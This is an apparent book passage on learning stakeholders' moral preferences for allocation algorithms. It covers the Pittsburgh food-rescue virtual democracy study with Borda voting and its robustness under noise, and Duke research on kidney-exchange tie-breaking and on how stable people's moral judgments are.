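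In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They assigned points to the levels of each factor, tried the rule on three to five comparisons and adjusted it. Writing a rule changed some people's minds. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could retrain their learned models. Many of these models therefore use about 100 answers to estimate about eight weights, far more answers per weight than in the Moral Machine.

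Before the third session, participants answered 50 new comparisons, which the researchers used only for testing. The researchers then showed each person both models as graphs, labelled X and Y so that nobody knew which was which. They also went through every test comparison on which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's answer, then asked which model better represented the person's thinking. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

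### When a person rejects the more accurate model

The table shows the share of the 50 test answers that each model predicted correctly. One of the 15 participants did not complete the test questions. The letters stand for donors (D), food rescue staff (F), recipient organisations (R) and volunteers (V).

| Participant | Learned model | Own rule |
|---|---|---|
| D2 | 86% | 68% |
| D4 | 78% | 68% |
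| F2 | 92% | 68% |
| F3 | 92% | 86% |
| R1 | 90% | 80% |
| R2 | 90% | 76% |
| R3 | 78% | 70% |
| R5 | 94% | 92% |
| R7 | 74% | 74% |
| V1 | 90% | 76% |
| V3 | 92% | 82% |
| V4 | 78% | 82% |
| V5 | 56% | 80% |
| V6 | 68% | 88% |

The learned models averaged 83% on the test questions and the rules averaged 78%. The rule did better for three people, all volunteers, and the learned model did better for the other ten. The test somewhat favoured the learned models. Many people had retrained their model after writing their rule, so the model was closer to their thinking when they took the test, and the test questions had the same format as the training questions.

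R2, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule over the learned model, although the rule matched 38 of his 50 answers and the model matched 45. He didn't trust his answers to the comparisons, so he didn't trust a model built from them. He thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

Held-out accuracy can't settle a disagreement like this, because it measures how well a model matches the person's answers, and R2 rejected his answers as the standard. His rule may leave out something he would care about in a real case. But he had seen both models and the cases where they went wrong, and the vote was his, which seems a good enough reason to use his rule.

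F3, a staff member, instead chose the learned model over the rule she had written. The rule appealed to her as an ideal, but she thought that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her two models differ partly because the two formats put her in different frames of mind. The comparisons reminded her of her daily work, and she focused on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote her rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. Other participants noticed a similar effect and found the comparisons emotional because they brought real organisations to mind.

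All 23 models voted, although only 15 people had made this choice. The other eight people (four of the six donors, three of the eight recipient representatives and one volunteer) had dropped out earlier because their jobs or schedules changed. Their learned models averaged 82% accuracy on held-out answers, but these people never compared the models' decisions with a rule of their own. Under the vote weights the project adopted, their models held about 20% of the total vote.

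### Who gets how many votes

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule for its simplicity and its resistance to prediction errors. They explained it to five participants at a workshop and asked later participants about it in interviews. People liked that every recipient organisation gets a score. Three also said it was hard to think of an alternative, so their approval may not mean much.

All but one of the participants thought a stakeholder's role should affect the weight of their vote. The researchers asked each participant how to split the votes among the stakeholder groups and used the average. They then divided each group's votes equally among its models.

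| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model | Group's share if all models counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% | 13% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% | 26% |

One employee's model counts as much as the models of five recipient organisations. Of the 15 people who gave weights, 13 put the staff highest, reasoning that the staff run the service and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last, because donors have no further part once the food leaves their premises.

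These weights matter because the groups wanted different things. Staff models put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on other factors, while the other groups gave roughly equal weight to every factor except size. In an invented case with three pantries, all the staff models rank them Near, Middle, Poor, and all the others rank them Poor, Near, Middle. With the project's weights, Near gets 2 × 46 + 1 × 54 = 146 points and Poor gets 2 × 54 = 108, so Near wins. If all 23 models counted equally, Poor would win by 40 points to 26.

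People who build a system together can reasonably decide that some of them should have more say, but the clients had no part in setting the voting weights. Volunteer V6 saw how these weights could affect her when the researchers showed her each group's average model. The staff gave little importance to food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair because many people had built it, but her trust in the charity fell.

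V6 could also be outvoted on one donation after another, because the Borda rule treats each donation separately. The proportional rules that Chandak and colleagues tested on the Moral Machine data would take earlier losses into account. These rules might suit food donations better than car accidents, since a pantry that misses one donation can still receive a later one.

Participants could also report their preferences strategically. Lee and colleagues consider this very unlikely to benefit them, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can foresee. That seems too optimistic for recipient organisations. One participant's food pantry was in a neighbourhood with a 53% poverty rate, and such a pantry would gain from extra weight on poverty in almost every decision. There is no sign that anyone did this, and a single recipient's model has only 3% of the vote. The incentive would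 grow if many organisations built models and knew that real deliveries depended on them.

Showing people each other's models had some benefits apart from the vote. Employees discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. F2 had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned that many didn't. Participants also said that the process made them trust the algorithm more. But they had volunteered for the study and were talking to the researchers who had built the system with them, and one donor said he thought it was fair because he had come to trust the researchers.

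### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues tested the finished system on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. For each, they compared the system's choice with the dispatcher's actual choice and with a random choice among eligible recipients. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation gets them all.

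| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to a single recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor neighbourhoods and slightly shortened the typical trip. Random choice spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but didn't favour poorer areas. The shorter trips are the most surprising result, because the charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives. They suggest that the dispatchers' habits had been inefficient as well as unfair.

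The gains would probably be smaller in practice. The replay excluded recipients that did not take the type of food on offer or were not open long enough that day, but a real dispatcher also has to reach someone by phone who will accept the donation. The replay also always used the system's own choice, while the design shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients and lets the dispatcher decide. Participants strongly supported this, since a dispatcher may know things that the eight factors leave out.

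The replay also can't show that the voting caused the improvement. Two of the factors record how recently and how often a recipient has received food, so almost any formula that gives these factors enough weight would spread donations more evenly. A fairer test of virtual democracy would compare it with a simple formula written by staff.

### From accuracy to noise

The vote uses predicted rankings, some of which are wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which aggregation rules would still give the same result as people's true rankings. Some of these researchers had also worked on the food system.

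They describe the errors with the Mallows model. Each voter has a true ranking, and the probability of predicting some other ranking falls with the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order:

P(predicted ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the number of reversed pairs, φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is close to 0, the prediction is almost always right, and when φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. If a voter's true ranking is A, B, C and φ is 0.5, the probabilities are:

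| Predicted ranking | Reversed pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% |

Summed over the rows, the prediction orders A and B correctly 67% of the time and A and C correctly 76% of the time. The noise is less likely to swap two alternatives the further apart they are in the true ranking. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) also uses this general property.

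Nobody can observe φ directly, but the researchers can measure how often a model predicts a comparison correctly. Kahng and colleagues link the two. Suppose that the test comparisons are between a voter's first choice and their k-th choice. The accuracy p is then

p = k/(1 − φᵏ) − (k − 1)/(1 − φᵏ⁻¹)

Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy in the food project at about 90%, but the amount of noise this implies depends on how far apart the recipients in each test pair were in the ranking. If they were neighbours (k = 2), the noise parameter φ would be only 0.11. Kahng and colleagues thought this too optimistic, because it would mean that the models almost never confuse recipients that are far apart. If the pairs were typically a first and a tenth choice (k = 10), φ would be about 0.71, and the models would order neighbouring recipients correctly only 58% of the time.

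The 90% figure also looks high, since only half of the learned models above reached it and the average accuracy was 83%. With k = 10, an accuracy of 83% gives a φ of about 0.78. But some misses may come from inconsistent answers rather than wrong models, so estimating the noise from accuracy may overstate it.

### Why Borda withstands this noise

In Procaccia's informal summary of the main theorem, prediction errors are unlikely to swap two alternatives if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. More precisely, for any accuracy above 50% and any small positive number ε, there is a constant T with the following property. If the average scores of two alternatives differ by at least 2T × k × log k points per voter, the predicted vote puts them in the right order with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters.

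The proof has four steps:

1. Under Mallows noise, large errors are rare. The probability that a voter's model places a given alternative at least s positions too low is at most φˢ/(1 − φ), and the same bound holds for placing it too high.
2. For an alternative's average score to drop by s points, the drops across all n voters must add up to at least n × s. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. Even after allowing for every way of dividing the drop among the voters, the total probability shrinks exponentially as n grows, provided s is large enough.
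3. If two alternatives start 2s points apart, they can only swap if the higher one loses at least s points or the lower one gains at least s.
4. The measured accuracy limits φ, which can be no more than ((1 − p)/p) raised to the power 1/(2k − 1). Substituting this limit gives the required gap in terms of accuracy.

The Borda rule works well here because it adds up each recipient's positions across the rankings. A typical error moves a recipient by a few places, which changes its score by a few points, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

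The theorem doesn't give a value for T, so the charity can't use it to work out how large a gap is safe with 23 models. Kahng and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. When most voters had similar true rankings, there were no swaps for φ up to 0.3, and at 0.4 the error rate was below 1% even for close pairs. At 0.9, the rate was above 40% for the closest pairs, but it fell quickly as the gap in scores widened.

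Unequal weights make the food project's vote less stable than you would expect from the number of models. Three employees have almost half the votes, so an error in one of their models moves the total a lot. Independent errors would cancel only about as well as they would among 12 equally weighted voters, by the standard formula for weighted averages.

Recipients with nearly equal scores will therefore often end up in the wrong order. The error is small by the group's own measure, but it matters to a pantry that keeps ranking just below the recipients shown on the dispatcher's screen.

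### How pairwise majorities can fail

Kahng and colleagues also proved a negative result about a large family of rules that follow pairwise majorities. When the majorities rank all the options without cycles, these rules return that ranking. The family includes the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins, and several other well-known methods.

Suppose 100 voters rank ten pantries, and φ is 0.5. Sixty put Hill first and River second. The other 40 put River first and Hill last, and everyone agrees on the order of the other eight. In the true rankings, Hill beats every other pantry by 60 to 40.

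In the predicted rankings, the first group's models put Hill above River only two-thirds of the time, because the two are next to each other in that group's list. This leaves Hill with about 40 votes. The second group's models wrongly put Hill above River less than 1% of the time, because the two are at opposite ends of that group's list. So Hill loses to River by about 60 to 40, and a rule that follows majorities will probably rank them in the wrong order. Adding voters makes this mistake more certain, because the errors, though random for each voter, hurt Hill far more often than they help it.

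Borda ranks River first with or without the errors. In the true rankings, River has 60 × 8 + 40 × 9 = 840 points and Hill has 60 × 9 = 540. But someone who believes in majority rule would say that Borda's result is wrong even with the true rankings. A robust rule in this sense gives the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones, but that result may still be unfair.

The negative result is also a worst case, because Kahng and colleagues prove that such electorates exist but not that they are common. In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017), researchers randomly swapped neighbouring candidates in simulated committee elections and counted the swaps needed to change the outcome. A version of Borda was the most robust rule, and a version of Copeland came second. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) found that Borda winners usually survive random swaps better than plurality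 winners do. Borda therefore seems a sensible choice when errors are random, but the case against Copeland is weaker than the theorem alone might suggest.

### Are the errors really random?

The proof assumes that each model's errors are independent of the others'. Under the Mallows model, errors in either direction are about equally likely, except near the top and bottom of a ranking. The food project gives some reasons to doubt both assumptions.

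Several participants gave the most points to medium-sized organisations and fewer to both small and large ones. A linear model can't represent this, because its score for size can only rise or fall steadily. The researchers tried adding squared terms, which captured this pattern better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, probably because there were too few answers to fit the extra weights, so they kept the linear version. The learned model for anyone with this preference will therefore tend to misrank medium-sized organisations in the same way for every donation.

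Adding voters doesn't cancel an error that they all share, as with misread icons in the Moral Machine. If every model places a medium-sized pantry five positions too low, the pantry's average Borda score drops by five points. All the learned models also use the same eight factors and the same kind of questions, which could produce other shared errors. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) also reports errors that lean one way in a different kind of preference model, language models that imitate voters.

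Some errors will also repeat over time. A pantry's size and neighbourhood change slowly, so a pantry that the models underrate this week will probably be underrated next week too. The factors for recent and total donations partly correct this, because a neglected pantry gradually moves up the rankings. But the theorem applies to one vote at a time and doesn't cover how errors build up over hundreds of donations.

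Accuracy figures don't show any of this. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, which studied models that fill in missing votes on online platforms where thousands of people discuss public issues. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

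A better check for the food system would be to have the participants rank the recipients themselves for a few dozen real donations, then compare the Borda result from those rankings with the one from their models. If the models gave too little food to some kind of organisation, the two results would differ consistently. Participants could not realistically rank hundreds of recipients by hand, but a shortlist of ten, including some low-ranked ones, would be enough to start with.

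### The tool that dispatchers use

The 2019 study ended with a plan to put the system into use. Dispatchers later got a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which became widely available in 2024. Food Rescue Hero, a nonprofit whose software 412 Food Rescue and other food rescue organisations use, makes the tool. Food Rescue Hero traces the tool's origins to a research partnership with Min Kyung Lee, the study's lead author, and Jonathan Lynn.

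When a dispatcher enters a donation, the tool first removes organisations that are closed or can't take that type of food. It then ranks the rest, placing organisations higher if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. The dispatcher makes the final decision.

| | The 2019 design | Suggested Nonprofits, as its maker describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the ranking | Weighted Borda vote of 23 preference models | One ranking system, with no mention of individual models or votes |
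| Distance | Yes | Yes |
| Time since last donation | Yes | Yes |
| Need in the neighbourhood | Poverty, income and food access | Not yet |
| Final decision | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |

Food Rescue Hero had planned to include local data on food insecurity. It left the data out because they have geographical gaps, and the tool would have worked less well for some of its partner organisations.

The two ranking factors in the description, distance and time since the last donation, are close to the two that the staff models weighted most heavily. The factors V6 had worried about are missing. The maker's explanation about data is plausible, and there is no evidence that anyone set out to favour the staff's view. But this tool would have given even an accurate model of V6 little relevant information.

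The maker reports that the tool helps organisations that had received little food. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, the maker's director of partner success, writes that the number of donations going to sites in the lowest quarter for donations has doubled since the launch. The article doesn't compare these sites with similar ones that didn't have the tool. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because a group chosen for its unusually low numbers tends to move back towards the average. The increase may also be small in absolute terms, since a pantry that used to get one delivery a season would now get two.

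## How stable and how predictable are judgments about kidney patients

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing living donor whose kidney they cannot use. Two patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and when several sets tie, it needs a way to choose which patients wait. A group of researchers centred on Duke University has used survey answers to break such ties. Members of the group later tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same question on another day, which the Moral Machine data could not show.

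### Weights that only break ties

Suppose a kidney exchange has three patient-donor pairs. One patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, and two patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one of the type B patients has to wait. With the standard algorithm, the choice between them depends on details of the software. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) bases this choice on people's judgments instead.

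The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In a first survey, 100 people each named four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most popular attributes to consider were age (80 for, 10 against), health behaviour such as drinking (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. In a second survey, 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs.

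The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. They wrote it in a form that gives each type of patient a positive weight p:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the same model as in the courtyard example, with p = e^(βu).

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
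| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking divides a patient's weight by 6 to 10, and cancer divides it by 3 to 4, whatever the patient's other attributes. The pooled answers therefore fit a linear score fairly well, although individual respondents may not judge patients that way.

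The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total weight. The respondents had not said whether two favoured patients should count for more than three others, so Freedman and colleagues did not let the weights reduce the number of transplants.

In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the algorithms with and without weights both found matches for about 62% of pairs. Every type of patient had about the same chance of a match without weights, but with them the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of this change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible partners whatever the weights.

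The sizes of the weights hardly mattered in the simulation. The results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced the survey weights with evenly spaced weights that ran from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. In principle, the sizes can change which solution wins. Suppose one solution saves a patient from the top row and one from the bottom row, and another saves two patients from the second row. The first wins by 1.003 to 0.472 with the survey weights, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 with the evenly spaced weights.

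So in this system a wrong weight does little harm unless it changes the order of the patients. The third and fourth rows are close enough for this to be a concern. The model predicts that about 60% of answers would favour the young heavy drinker over the older patient who rarely drinks, and a different group of respondents could reverse that order. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They advise against using the weights in a real exchange without input from patients, donors and medical staff. A committee normally sets the priorities in such an exchange.

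### Letting different views break different ties

Under the pooled weights, the top-ranked patient wins almost every tie, even though some respondents preferred others. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), uses the same answers to fit a normal distribution over sets of weights, which describes how the importance of age, drinking and cancer varies across people. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set at random and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's kidney, so less common views decide some ties. This resembles the lottery over voters that Feffer and colleagues considered for self-driving cars, but it draws from a fitted distribution instead of from real people.

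Freedman scored each match by the recipient's rank in the ordering that the program had drawn, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median across simulated runs was 3.24 with the new method, 3.66 with a single set of weights and 4.06 with no weights. This test favours the new method because it scores all three algorithms by the drawn orderings, and only the new method uses those orderings to choose matches. A stronger test would measure how well the matches fit the actual respondents' judgments.

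Both versions also use only one answer per person per pair. If someone chose the patient with cancer over the heavy drinker, the data don't show whether they held a firm view or chose almost at random.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked the same people to judge the same pairs of kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second through the research website Prolific. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers changed the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only the participants who gave at least 300 answers,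 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

A person's response stability for a repeated pair is the share of showings on which they chose their usual patient, meaning the one they chose more often. The lowest possible value is therefore 50%.

In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on the three repeated pairs with an obvious answer, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three controversial pairs. In the first study, it was 89.7% on the only pair that really divided people. Some people never changed their answer to a controversial pair, while others chose each patient equally often. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

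Carelessness seems a poor explanation for why people switched answers. On one controversial pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average to give their unusual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. In the second study, they were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The amount of information alone doesn't explain the switching either, since one of the obvious pairs differed in all five features. The best predictor was the gap between the two patients in the person's own fitted scores. People switched more often when the gap was smaller (a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap and stability on the controversial pairs).

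In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each patient now had eight features, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

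People's answers were again less stable on pairs that were close under their fitted models. Part of this link comes from the measure itself, because someone who answers erratically gets small fitted weights, and small weights make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues largely avoided this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same length, and they still found the link.

### When the fitted model changes

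A person can also drift in ways that six repeated pairs do not reveal. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Their measure of model stability corrects for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two sessions' models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

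The researchers then split the participants at the median on both measures. "Stable" here means only more stable than the typical participant.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

People who were unstable on both measures were much harder to predict than people who were stable on both. A neural network version of the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate on held-out answers that was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups. Predictions for the least stable people also tended to get worse with time, and this was clear for the models from three of the four sessions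 that the researchers tested.

Low model stability does not necessarily show that people changed how they decide. Someone with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce different models in different sessions, because each model has only about 60 answers to learn from. Boerstler and colleagues thought low stability did show a change. In their second study, the models from one person's different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 89% for a simulated person who applied a fixed rule without error. A fairer comparison would use a simulated person whose weights are fixed but whose answers are as noisy as those of real people.

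In the same study, models of different people agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, only about 6 points less than models of the same person trained on different sessions. The true difference between people is probably larger, because more data makes a model less erratic. The researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, but trained the same-person models on one session each.

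### The most that any model can get right

As in the courtyard example, the stability of people's responses limits how accurately a model can predict them. If someone chooses one patient in a certain pair 86% of the time, and nothing a model can observe shows when they will choose the other, even the best possible model will be right only 86% of the time on that pair.

Two of the person's own answers agree even less often. They match if both are the usual answer or both are the unusual one:

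0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

So a perfect model predicts this person's next answer better than their previous answer does. At a stability of 70%, two answers from the same person agree 58% of the time, and at 99% they agree 98% of the time. In a group that averages 86% stability but varies as widely as the participants in the second study, two answers would agree about 80% of the time. The very stable people pull the average agreement up.

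Because of this ceiling, a model's accuracy can understate how often it predicts a person's usual answer. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions like this one. If it predicts the person's usual answer on a share s of them, its accuracy is 0.86s + 0.14(1 − s). Setting this equal to 0.80 gives s = 0.92, so most of the model's apparent errors come from the person departing from their usual answer.

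In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues trained several kinds of models on data from the Duke group's repeated sessions, with accuracy ranging from about 86% to 92%. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, average stability across the six repeated pairs was 93%, so these models may not have had much room to improve, though this is uncertain because the six pairs were not a random sample of the questions. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high, since a random split of the answers could put the same repeated pair in both the training and the test data. Adding each participant's stability to the model's inputs changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse.

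Measured stability is a little too high when people see a pair only a few times, because researchers decide which answer was "usual" after seeing the responses. Someone who flipped a coin every time would score 66% on average over six showings and 62% over ten. The real ceiling on hard pairs is therefore probably somewhat lower than the published averages suggest.

### What unstable answers do to a group decision

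If everyone is equally unstable, a large survey still finds the right majority. The unusual answers on the two sides partly cancel, so the majority looks smaller than it is but stays on the same side. For example, Boerstler and colleagues report that people chose the first patient in one controversial pair 52.9% of the time. If everyone had a stability of 86%, then 54% of people would usually prefer the first patient. With only 52 participants, both figures are too close to 50% to tell which patient most people prefer.

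When one side's answers are less stable than the other's, the winner can depend on how many times we ask each person. Suppose 55 people choose patient A 70% of the time, and 45 people choose patient B 95% of the time. If we ask everyone once, A gets about 41 votes (55 × 0.70 + 45 × 0.05) and B gets 59. If we ask everyone ten times and count each person's more frequent answer, the result is close to a tie, because some of A's supporters will happen to pick B at least half the time. If we ask fifty times, A will almost certainly win, by about 55 to 45.

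A's win isn't obviously the better result. If A's supporters waver because they hardly care, the single survey reflects how strongly people feel, as the noise did in Alipour and Goyal's analysis of voting. But if they waver because the questionnaire is badly written for people like them, they lose their majority in the single survey for no good reason. Measuring stability alone doesn't show why they waver.

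### What people say while they decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how people reach their answers. Each person thought aloud while choosing a patient from each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from the earlier work on stability, where many people had changed their answers. The interviewees also disagreed about these two pairs, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

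Participants usually ignored some of the six features. Most ignored how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, and several ignored differences that seemed too small, such as two years on the waiting list. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One participant said that losing a parent was as terrible for one child as for two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations".

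When a choice was still hard, people decided in different ways. Eight picked the patient who did better on a single important feature, though not all used the same feature. Four gave each patient points. One of these four counted three advantages for the first patient and two for the second, then added that dependents and years of life should weigh more. When the interviewers asked which of five strategies matched their own, many chose the one based on weights, but they could only say which features mattered more, not give exact numbers.

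A linear model can misdescribe this reasoning even when it predicts most answers. Suppose someone thinks that having any dependents is worth as much as six extra years of life, and that the number of dependents is irrelevant. The best straight-line approximation over zero to four dependents gives each dependent a value of 1.2 years. Now compare two patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
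| Years of life gained | 10 | 8 |
| Dependents | 1 | 4 |
| Score under the person's rule | 10 + 6 = 16 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Score under the linear model | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 | 8 + 4.8 = 12.8 |

The person chooses patient 1 and the model chooses patient 2. The model gives too little weight to the first dependent and too much to each additional one, so when both patients have dependents, its mistakes always favour the larger family. If many people reason this way, their models will all make the same error, as the linear models in Pittsburgh did with medium-sized food pantries.

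Another interviewee put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients: Ana gains 20 years and has no dependents, Ben gains 16 and has one, and Carl gains 12 and has two. This rule favors Ben over Ana, because their years are close and he has a dependent. It favors Carl over Ben, because their years are also close and Carl has more dependents. But it favors Ana over Carl, because she gains eight more years. These choices form a cycle, as majority votes can. Any model that gives each patient a single score puts the three in order, so it must get at least one pair wrong, even if the person always follows the same rule.

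Models can represent some of these habits. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) split each decision into two steps. First, the model learns how a person edits each feature, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less value to each additional unit. These edits can also depend on another feature, such as counting dependents only if the patient is young. A fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry then combines the edited features. These models were at least as accurate on kidney decisions as earlier ones, and people can read the rules the models learn.

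Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a model follows a person's actual reasoning, since quite different rules can give the same answers on most pairs. People's explanations are also imperfect evidence, because people may leave out things that influenced them or make their reasoning seem neater than it was. A threshold that the model learns and the person also mentions would be more convincing than one found only in the model or only in the explanation.

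### Noise, indecision or a change of mind

The simplest account of unstable answers is that people have fixed preferences and apply them imperfectly. Random utility models assume this, and they predict the main pattern in the data. In a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a gap of 1.8 between two patients' scores gives a stability of 86%, and smaller gaps give lower stability. We would therefore expect instability to be concentrated in close calls even if nobody ever changed their mind. The 55 people in the larger survey whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable also fit this account. There is also a moral argument for this account, because a patient's chances should not depend on whether a respondent was tired that day.

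But some of the variation may reflect indecision rather than error or a change in people's views. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 questions about kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

The researchers tested two simple ways to interpret the coin-flip answers. Ignoring them gives the less popular patient 11% of the remaining votes, and splitting them evenly between the patients gives 23%. In the group that had to choose, the less popular patient got 17%, a statistically significant difference from both. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, so many of them had a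 leaning but preferred not to act on it.

McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons for not favoring either patient. The patients may seem equally deserving, both may have a very strong or a very weak claim, or each may be better in some respects and worse in others. Forcing a choice hides these reasons. It could also make someone look inconsistent when they steadily believe that neither patient should have priority. A lottery is the natural way for a tie-breaking algorithm to respect that view.

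The interviews give the best evidence for learning. Four of the 20 people changed a stated opinion as they talked. One had said that working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. This person changed their view for a reason, so a model that averages their old and new answers would represent a view they no longer hold. Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. If they make different assumptions about the missing information on different days, their answers will vary even though their values stay the same.

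In the survey, people with stable answers came to rely more on their most important feature over the sessions. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired of reading eight features per patient and settled on a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't distinguish between these explanations.

The order of a person's answers can help show whether their inconsistency is random. Suppose someone sees the same pair ten times and chooses A six times, then B four times. Their response stability is 60%, the same as if the As and Bs were mixed. But only two of the 210 possible orders of six As and four Bs have a single switch, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pattern doesn't show whether the person switched for a good reason, and the order is of little use when someone departs from their usual answer only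 once or twice.

### Which answer should count?

For the person who chose A six times and then B four times, the possible rules disagree:

| Answer that counts | Result | Works best if | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | Attention fades over the sessions | The person had not yet thought about the problem |
| Last | B | The person learned from earlier questions | The person had started to use shortcuts |
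| Average or most frequent | A | The answers vary around a fixed view | It mixes in a view the person has given up |
| Considered | Unknown until we ask | The person can explain the change | It takes time, and the interviewer may influence the answer |

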